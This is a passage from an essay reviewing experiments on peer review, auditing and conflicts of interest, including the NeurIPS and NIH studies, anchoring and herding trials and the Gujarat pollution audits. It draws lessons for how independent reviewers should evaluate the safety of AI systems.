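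The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also can't show whether feedback is better than none, because both groups received some and both improved. But this sort of feedback is unlikely to help much, because it mainly tells reviewers whether they are harsher or more generous than their colleagues, and that difference explained almost none of the disagreement in the later study of four Norwegian funders. In that study, Hesselberg and colleagues expected clearer criteria and more structured review forms to help more, but still only slightly.

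Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, covered both experiments in a 2023 review of ten trials. The review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, concludes that training may do little or nothing for the quality of peer review, and rates the certainty of the video trial's evidence as very low. A more recent study, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, reports that doctoral students' reviews improved by 0.36 points on average after a full course, as scored by journal editors who didn't know which reviews were written beforehand. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

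One trial in the Cochrane review tested how many of nine errors in a paper reviewers could find, which is a more useful measure than agreement. Among the 418 reviewers, those with training found 3.25 errors on average and those without found 2.7. Training helped slightly, but trained reviewers still missed almost two-thirds of the errors.

### Do review scores predict results?

The strongest evidence that review scores predict results comes from a 2015 paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which Science in the Classroom reproduces with notes in *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. The NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 the best. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, led to about 19% fewer citations.

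Reviewers could have achieved this just by favouring famous scientists, whose work attracts citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, experience, previous funding and institutions. The gap shrank only to 15%, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals themselves. Worse scores were also associated with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

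Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

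The results are compatible. They differ partly because the second analysis left out the worst-scoring grants, which narrowed the range of scores. The two teams also asked different questions. Li and Agha asked whether better-scoring grants do better on average, and Fang and colleagues asked whether the score can predict which particular grant will do better. Even in the narrower group, each percentile point of better score went with 9.6 more citations, so a ten-point advantage went with about 96 more, which is a large average difference. But the standard deviation of citations across all the grants was 574, so for any single grant, luck and other factors that the score missed could easily outweigh that advantage.

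A funder that awards thousands of grants can benefit from such a weak signal, because luck evens out over many decisions. Someone deciding whether to release one AI system does not have that advantage. If safety scores were only this informative, they would slightly improve release decisions on average but would be little help in judging a particular system.

### What became of the 2014 NeurIPS papers

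Seven years after the NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations for all the conference's papers, including those that only one committee had judged. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' average quality score and later citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

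Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The claim about poor papers seems overstated, since a correlation of 0.22 is weak and the 584 untraced papers might have changed it. Range restriction may also explain some of the difference between the two results, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores.

Reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, a reviewer's confidence in a company's risk report may partly reflect how clearly the company wrote it.

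Correlations in later data vary widely. For accepted papers, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and 0.15 across several years of ICLR. Huang and Zhou found a correlation of 0.57 in 126 ICLR papers from 2025, and 0.43 among the accepted ones. But they deliberately sampled papers from across the whole range of scores, which raises the correlation, and excluded papers that nobody had cited.

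The result also depends on what counts as success. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used citation patterns to estimate how much each of about 22,000 ICLR papers had redirected later research. Reviewers' scores were essentially unrelated to this measure, and rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to rank in the top tenth.

None of these is a perfect measure of a paper's quality. Citations partly reflect fashion and fame, which can also influence reviewers, so some of the correlation may be shared error. The evidence still suggests that expert scores contain some information about later results, but much less than people usually assume when they choose among the strongest candidates.

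### When nobody sees the outcome

Researchers could find these weak relationships only because they had hundreds or thousands of results to count. Reviewers of AI systems may never get that feedback about catastrophes, the outcome that matters most. Suppose they believe each system they approve has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the real chance is 1 in 100. After 100 approvals, there would still be a 37% chance that no catastrophe had happened (0.99 to the power of 100). That chance would fall to 5% only after about 300 approvals, and by then both the systems and the reviewers would probably have changed.

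A company could raise agreement by giving all its reviewers the same briefing and evidence, but this might also increase the error they share. Without outcomes to compare against, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the reviewers had become more accurate.

The trial that counted errors in papers offers a partial way around this, because its organisers already knew the right answers. Someone could similarly hide flaws in a risk report, or train a model to have a dangerous behaviour, and count how many reviewers find the problem. This would measure validity directly, without waiting for a disaster. It would work only for dangers someone already knows how to create, so reviewers could do well and still miss a danger nobody has thought of.

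## Are reviewers swayed by earlier scores, by each other and by reputation?

Reviewers who start with different opinions can still come to share an error, because one may persuade the others or all of them may have seen the same number or famous name before they began. Anchoring means staying too close to a number or judgement seen or given earlier. Herding means moving towards the opinion of the first speaker or the majority. Experiments on expert reviewers have found that some of these influences have large effects and others have little or none.

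### A reviewer's own first score

At many conferences, reviewers can change their scores after authors reply to the reviews, but they rarely do. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers changed the score in only about 10% of reviews. The replies may have been weak, or the reviewers may have anchored on their first scores. Data from a real conference can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how much a given reply should have changed the score.

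Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, avoided this problem by inventing a paper. They asked 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, to review it in one-to-one video calls. The paper described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops and showed its main result in an animated graph. Half of the reviewers saw the animation, which ended with a large improvement. The other half saw only the first frame, where the improvement was tiny. After this second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

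By then both groups had seen the same paper, so their final scores should have been about the same without anchoring. Blaming a technical fault gave reviewers no reason to punish the authors for a mistake.

| | Overall score (1–10) | Score for the evidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen graph, before revising | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Frozen graph, after revising | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Working graph from the start | 6.04 | 2.35 |

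Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring in either score, but the overall-score result is very weak evidence against anchoring. They had planned a trial that could detect a gap of 0.25 points, and reviewers' scores varied more than they expected. With 54 reviewers in each group and variances of 2.53 and 2.00, the standard error of the gap is √(2.53 ÷ 54 + 2.00 ÷ 54), or 0.29 points. Such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about two and a half standard errors, or 0.7 points. The frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), so the trial would still have found no significant anchoring if every reviewer had refused to change the overall score.

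The evidence score is more informative because the frozen graph clearly lowered it, and the revisions closed the whole gap. Partial anchoring is still possible, but these reviewers were evidently willing to correct a specific judgement when they saw clear proof that it was wrong.

The reviewers could also change their minds easily, because only the experimenter saw them revise their scores and they could blame the fault for their first opinion. Liu and colleagues point out that reviewers may defend a first opinion harder when their colleagues can see it. Reviewers who weren't confident in their judgement ended up about half a point below their counterparts in the comparison group, but there were only 13 of them in each group, so this could easily be chance.

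### Other reviewers' scores

There is much better evidence that reviewers move towards other people's scores. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment inside a real competition for medical research ideas, in which 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools reviewed 47 proposals. After entering their own scores, most reviewers saw a made-up range, such as 2–5, presented as the scores of other anonymous reviewers. The researchers always set this range above or below the reviewer's own score.

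Reviewers changed their score in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point on an eight-point scale. In all but one case they moved towards the invented scores. Reviewers in a control group could also revise their scores but didn't see anyone else's, and they changed none of their 30 reviews. The competition used only the original scores to choose winners. If it had used the revised ones, only about a third of the winners would have kept their places.

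Taking other reviewers' scores into account is usually sensible. If four equally good reviewers score a proposal independently, the best estimate gives each score the same weight, so a reviewer who learns the other three scores should move three-quarters of the way towards their average. The medical reviewers moved much less than that, and Teplitskiy and colleagues note that by this standard they gave other people's opinions too little weight.

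The revised scores are misleading when someone treats them as separate opinions. Suppose three reviewers give a system 3, 5 and 7, see one another's scores, and move to 4, 5 and 6. The average is still 5 and nobody has examined the system again, but the spread has halved, so the panel looks more certain than it did before. If the scores they saw were wrong, as the invented ones were, every reviewer's score now contains part of the same error.

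Women also changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. The analysis adjusted for seniority, confidence and how far each score was from those of the proposal's other real reviewers. After reviewers exchange scores, a panel's average therefore leans towards the members who are least willing to change theirs, whether or not they are the most accurate.

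In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues combined this experiment with a second one, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals competing for $250,000. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism influences reviewers more than praise does, so sharing scores favours safe projects with few obvious weaknesses.

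That conclusion is less certain than the finding that scores move. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, points out that a reviewer who has already given a high score has little room to raise it. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could move either way, the shifts were 0.62 points down and 0.56 up, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the more detailed analyses by Lane and colleagues still show a larger downward shift in this group, so the question is open. Boudreau also overstates the movement towards other people's scores by calling it nearly universal. Nearly all the changes were in that direction, but in the first experiment more than half of the reviews didn't change.

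In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. One had given a proposal 5 out of 9, saw an invented range of 1–3, and lowered the score to 3. The reviewer explained that the applicants hadn't said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria, and that the clinical impact would be minimal. The reviewer may have found real flaws on a second look, or may have been justifying a decision already made. Lane and colleagues favour the first explanation for such comments, while Boudreau thinks the second is also possible. Someone reading the finished review would see a reasonable scientific objection and wouldn't know that an invented range had prompted it.

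### Speaking first, and discussing as a group

Who speaks first in a discussion seems to matter little once reviewers have written down their own opinions. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 papers at ICML, another large machine learning conference. They chose papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

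The requests worked fairly well. The most positive reviewer started 53% of the discussions in one group and 9% in the other, and the first speakers' average scores differed by 1.27 points on a six-point scale. If reviewers followed the first speaker, papers in the first group should have been accepted more often. The conference accepted 21% of them and 25% of those in the second group, a difference that could be chance.

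The trial was large enough to suggest that a positive start gives little advantage, if any. The 95% confidence interval ran from a disadvantage of 8 percentage points to an advantage of 1. The requests changed how often the most positive reviewer went first by only 44 percentage points, so the effect of that reviewer going first could be a little more than twice the measured effect (1 ÷ 0.44). Even then, the advantage would probably be no more than two or three percentage points.

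The reviewers' scores still moved closer together. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. This is the same pattern as in the example of 3, 5 and 7.

First speakers could still matter in other settings. These reviewers had already submitted written reviews and could read everyone else's, so they learned little from the opening comment. Stelmakh and colleagues describe earlier laboratory research in which the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than its members' private opinions did. But the first speakers in that research had volunteered, so they may simply have been more forceful people.

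The few direct tests mostly suggest that discussion doesn't bring separate panels' judgments of the same work closer together, as it should if it brought reviewers closer to the truth. In a study from 2000, cited by Stelmakh and colleagues, Hofer and colleagues had pairs of reviewers judge the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs.

In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues found much the same for research grants, in an experiment that Boudreau describes in detail. They matched 30 reviewers by expertise, divided them at random into two panels, and gave both panels the same 65 proposals to the Academy of Finland. In each panel, two members scored each proposal independently, and then the panel discussed it and agreed on a score.

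| Comparison between the two panels | Agreed score after discussion | Average of the two independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Proposals at least two points apart on a six-point scale | 26% | 14% |
| Same side of the line for funding | 65% | 69% |

The panels agreed no better after their meetings than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. They may have agreed less, but with 65 proposals the smaller differences aren't reliable. Averages also tend to be less extreme than single scores, which by itself makes large gaps rarer.

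An Australian experiment looks more favourable to panels. Clarke and colleagues had two panels evaluate the same 60 fellowship applications, and the panels made the same funding decision on 83% of them. But that figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance, which also inflated the similar raw figure at NeurIPS. The experiment also didn't compare the panels' decisions with a simple average of their members' first scores, so we can't tell from it what the discussion added.

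Most review meetings may change scores very little. Pina and colleagues, who found unusually high agreement among reviewers of European fellowships, also compared the scores for 24,897 proposals before and after the reviewers met. The correlation between the average of the independent scores and the final agreed score was 0.96. The two differed by ten or more points out of 100 for only 1.5% of proposals, and these generally ended up with low scores.

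Discussion can be useful even if it doesn't make panels agree more with each other. A faulty proof that one reviewer points out, unlike a score, is something the others can check for themselves. None of these experiments counted the mistakes that discussion corrected, so they are stronger evidence against treating consensus as a sign of accuracy than against letting reviewers talk.

### Reputation

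In an experiment summarized by Boudreau, Huber and colleagues (2022) found the largest effect of reputation. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review one paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, who was then starting his career. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Among those who sent in a review, 59% of those who saw Smith's name recommended accepting the paper or asking for minor changes, compared with 24% of those who saw no name and 10% of those who saw Inoua's.

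Everyone reviewed the same text, so the paper itself can't explain the differences. However, the evidence comes from a single paper and from about as large a gap in fame as economics can offer. More ordinary differences in status have smaller effects. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had reviewers judge the same computer science conference papers with and without authors' names, and found that seeing the names gave an advantage to famous authors and prestigious institutions. Pleskac and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 530 abstracts for a psychology conference. When reviewers could see the names, each step up in the co-authors' average seniority raised the score by about 0.19 standard deviations, an advantage that largely disappeared when the names were hidden.

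Famous authors may usually do better work, in which case reviewers who can't be sure about a paper are right to consider who wrote it. Boudreau takes this argument seriously, and experiments that only compare scores can't refute it. In the study by Pleskac and colleagues, seeing authors' names changed reviewers' scores without making them noticeably more accurate. Observers attended the 108 talks that came from the abstracts. Neither the scores given with names nor those given without them predicted the quality of the talk, the size of the audience or the number of questions. Both were related, about equally, to whether the work was eventually published.

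Hiding authors' names doesn't have a consistent effect on how strict reviewers are. In an experiment with about 1,500 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Blank (1991) found that the journal accepted 10.6% of papers when reviewers couldn't see the names and 14.1% when they could. At the *BMJ*, a medical journal, the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection were about half as high when the names were hidden. It is also difficult to hide who wrote a paper, and reviewers in Blank's experiment correctly guessed the author about 46% of the time.

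The *BMJ* experiment, by Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), is especially relevant to safety reviews because it also measured whether reviewers noticed mistakes. The researchers inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. On average, they mentioned about two of the errors. Knowing who had written the paper influenced what these reviewers recommended but made no detectable difference to how many errors they found.

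Evaluators who work in a developer's offices know whose system they are reviewing. If the same pattern holds for AI, a company's reputation for taking safety seriously would affect reviewers' overall verdict on its system more than it would affect which problems they find.

### Background information

Information about a case can influence experts in the same way as a name. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), a trial by several of the researchers who ran the herding experiment, found that novice reviewers were biased against papers they were told had been rejected before. A past rejection is some evidence of a paper's quality, but committees disagree so often that a reviewer who gives it much weight may score a paper badly just because it was unlucky the first time.

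The best-known research on this problem is about fingerprints. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't recognize the prints and were told they came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints didn't match, one said there wasn't enough information to decide, and one repeated the original judgement.

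Five examiners are too few to show how common such reversals are. Some might also have changed their minds without the story, as grant reviewers did when they scored the same summaries twice. But experience evidently didn't stop these examiners from reversing their judgments, even though comparing two fingerprints is a much narrower task than judging a research proposal, let alone the safety of an AI system.

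Financial auditors are the closest comparison to AI reviewers, because they often start with a figure from the company they are supposed to check. In an experiment published in 1982, William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker asked auditors which values in a client's accounts they would accept without further investigation. The auditors' answers shifted towards the client's own unaudited figure. Liu and colleagues looked for anchoring in reviewers who had seen clear proof that their first impression was wrong. The auditors' anchoring is more worrying, because an auditor who treats a doubtful figure as normal may never look for such proof.

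A safety reviewer who starts by reading the company's finished risk report is in a similar position. If the report rates the risk "very low", the reviewer may check whether the evidence is compatible with that rating instead of making an independent estimate from the same evidence, which might have been higher. This is an inference from how accountants behave, and people who review AI systems could be more or less susceptible. Reviewers with months of access can gather their own evidence, which should weaken the effect, but they have no equivalent of the invoices and bank records that auditors can use to check a doubtful figure.

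## What happens to a reviewer's judgement when there is a conflict of interest?

In Kinney and Uecker's experiment, auditors leaned towards a client's unaudited figures even though they had no real client to please. In a real audit, the client pays the firm and may also decide whether to rehire it the next year. Conflicts of interest like this can change a verdict in several ways, some of which don't involve dishonesty.

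### How a conflict affects a review

A company that picks its own reviewers can replace a strict one, so reviewers who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Reviews can also become more lenient when every reviewer is honest. Suppose some reviewers have higher standards than others, and companies rehire only those who approve their work. The lenient reviewers will end up with most of the business, even if no reviewer changes their standards.

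Career hopes create a similar pressure. A reviewer who would like a job at the company may avoid annoying people there, which is one reason for rules that restrict moves from reviewing a company to working for it. The reviewer could also try to impress the company by finding a lot of problems.

Reviewers may find it unpleasant to criticise their friends, and friends can trade favours. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described collusion rings at conferences, whose members arranged to review one another's papers and then recommended accepting them. Shared beliefs can have a similar effect without any arrangement, since a reviewer who thinks an approach is promising will probably be kinder to others who use it.

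Reviewers may not notice that a conflict of interest is affecting their judgement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" and argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. If so, telling reviewers to be honest won't help much, because most of them believe they already are.

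### Leaning towards the side one works for

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outsider who might invest in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

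The gap is small, but these auditors had unusually good reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. The experiment also involved no real client or fee, so the influence in a real audit could be larger. However, because the cases had no right answer, the experiment can't show which group was biased, and the investor's auditors may have been too harsh.

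Having reviewers make their own estimate first may not prevent anchoring. Half of the auditors worked out the right accounting before judging the company's version and half did so afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference.

The next two experiments put members of the public, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four. One person was selling an imaginary company, one was buying it, and each had an adviser. The advisers reported to their clients and then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They could earn a bonus if this estimate was close to $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had put on the company.

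The sellers' advisers privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same information and stood to gain by being accurate. They knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

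The type of incentive made no detectable difference to advisers' private estimates, whether they received a fixed fee, a payment that depended on the sale price, or a chance of future business from the client. In the last experiment every adviser received a fixed fee, and the gap was still about $5 million. The gap was not clearly larger when advisers had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients than when they had never met them.

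This is weak evidence that money and friendship don't matter, because each experiment had 56 advisers, the payments were a few dollars, and a short chat creates a much weaker bond than a long friendship. But a fixed fee evidently isn't enough to make people impartial once they have taken a side. The finding applies most directly to people who help a company and then judge it, such as a consultant who designs a developer's safeguards and later evaluates them. A reviewer who has never helped the company is closer to the auditors, whose verdicts differed much less.

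### Sponsors and the results of research

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17–1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19–1.51). For harmful side effects, the evidence was too uncertain to show whether sponsored studies differed (1.37, 0.64–2.93).

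The usual checks on a trial's methods didn't reveal the problem. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version of the review, found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomly assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment.

A sponsor can influence a study in ways that checking how it was run would miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several, including how the researchers frame the question, design the study and describe the results. For example, a trial might compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, which would mislead doctors even if every step was carried out correctly. Similarly, an AI developer could choose a safety test that its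 model was likely to pass and then run it perfectly. A reviewer who checked only how the developer ran the test would find nothing wrong.

Sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random, so some of the gap may arise because companies invest in drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The review also found, from only six papers, that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, 0.70–0.98). The companies' choice of drugs can't easily explain that. A reader who looks only at the conclusions will therefore be influenced more by the sponsor than one who looks at the results.

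### When the biased reviewer knows the most

Excluding everyone who has a tie to the work removes a source of bias, but it can also make decisions worse, because the people closest to the work often understand it best. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured the effects of both bias and expertise at the NIH.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's research in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have confused closeness with quality. To separate the two, Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, uses the fact that NIH committees have both permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were close to the same number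 of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent ones. If their work was equally good on average, any difference in their success came from how much influence their close reviewers had.

Li's draft paper covers almost 100,000 applications for NIH funding. Each additional permanent reviewer whose research was close to the applicant's raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had been a quarter of a standard deviation higher. So reviewers favoured work like their own, but they were also better at judging it. The link between an application's quality and its success was more than 50% stronger when at least one permanent reviewer was close to the applicant. Li measured quality by citations to papers on the proposed work, which applicants often published even if the NIH turned them down.

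The benefits of the close reviewers' expertise only slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li estimated that the quality of funded research would fall by about 3% without these reviewers' influence, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In the published article, Li concludes a little more cautiously than in the draft that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

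A simple model in the draft helps to explain why a biased expert can still be useful. The reviewer recommends a proposal if

expected quality > funder's threshold − reviewer's bias

Suppose the quality of proposals is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the funder could get a value of 6 by spending the money on something else. The reviewer can see each proposal's quality exactly, but the funder can't see it at all. Without advice, the funder would reject every proposal and always get 6, because the average proposal is worth only 5.

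| Reviewer's bias | Recommends proposals above | Average quality of recommended proposals | Funder's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.0 | 6.80 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

An unbiased expert improves the funder's result by 0.80, and a bias of 1 reduces that gain by only 0.05, to 0.75. The loss is small because the extra proposals that get funded are only slightly below the threshold. But the loss grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of 4 cancels the whole gain, and with any more bias the funder would do better to ignore the reviewer.

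Less bias is acceptable in safety reviews than in grant reviews, because approving a dangerous system may do far more harm than funding a mediocre grant. If every point below the threshold did ten times as much damage, a bias of 1 would reduce the 0.8 that expertise adds by 0.5. A bias of 2 would reduce it by 2.0, leaving the decision-maker worse off than without the expert. The model assumes that decision-makers know how biased the reviewer is, but in practice they rarely do.

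The NIH results concern intellectual closeness, which brings knowledge along with bias. They don't justify using reviewers who own shares in the company, because shares give reviewers a reason to favour the company without making them better informed. Friendship is somewhere in between, since people often make friends by working on the same problems.

Li's 3% also leaves out the effect on people who expect unfair treatment. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, Li points out that researchers who think the NIH is biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Citations to existing proposals can't measure the work these researchers never propose.

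### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid inspection comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited the factory three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

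The audit system had sensible formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But few people trusted the results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. So auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and inventing the readings.

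The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They chose about half at random and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again in a random fifth of cases, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat inspections are called back-checks.
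- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges back-check some of these factories too, to see how truthful ordinary audits were.

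The auditors weren't very truthful. For particulates (fine particles in smoke), they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. Factories knew when an auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day, which might explain part of the gap. But that can't easily explain why 73% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors also missed many factories that were far cleaner than the law required, probably because making up a reading within the limit cost less than taking a real one.

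The new system cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of particulate readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

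Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the measured reduction, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings count for less.

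Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing better work if nobody was checking it. Back-checks would have had less effect if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business. A randomly assigned auditor might still have skipped measurements if the fee didn't cover them. There is some separate evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect. The pollution they reported under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

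These results are more encouraging than those of the experiments with advisers, in which a bonus for accuracy didn't remove the bias. One likely reason is that many of the auditors were knowingly inventing numbers. People can stop doing that when they no longer benefit from it, but a bias they underestimate is harder to correct. The new system also changed whom the auditors worked for, while the advisers had already taken their client's side when they made their private estimates.

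Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national rules adopted only part of this approach. They bar auditors with financial or family ties to a project and call for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But they don't address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid, and companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

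AI reviews could adopt random assignment and central payment fairly directly. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be much harder, because it requires a trustworthy measure of the truth. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but when a reviewer judges that the risk of losing control of an AI model is low, a second reviewer can usually offer only another judgement. A bonus for matching that judgement would reward agreement rather than accuracy, and reviewers could earn it by guessing what their colleagues would say.

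### Who pays for ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) treated the change as a natural experiment. It compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, because Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

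While S&P charged investors, its bond ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from being generous. This pattern makes it less likely that S&P changed its standards for all issuers.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since S&P could have been too strict before. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) is a better test of accuracy because it also includes data on which companies defaulted. Companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than similar companies, but they defaulted just as often. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, so they seem to have noticed that the ratings were too generous.

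Separating reviewers from the people who win business may help. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Griffin and Tang about how one credit rating agency rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

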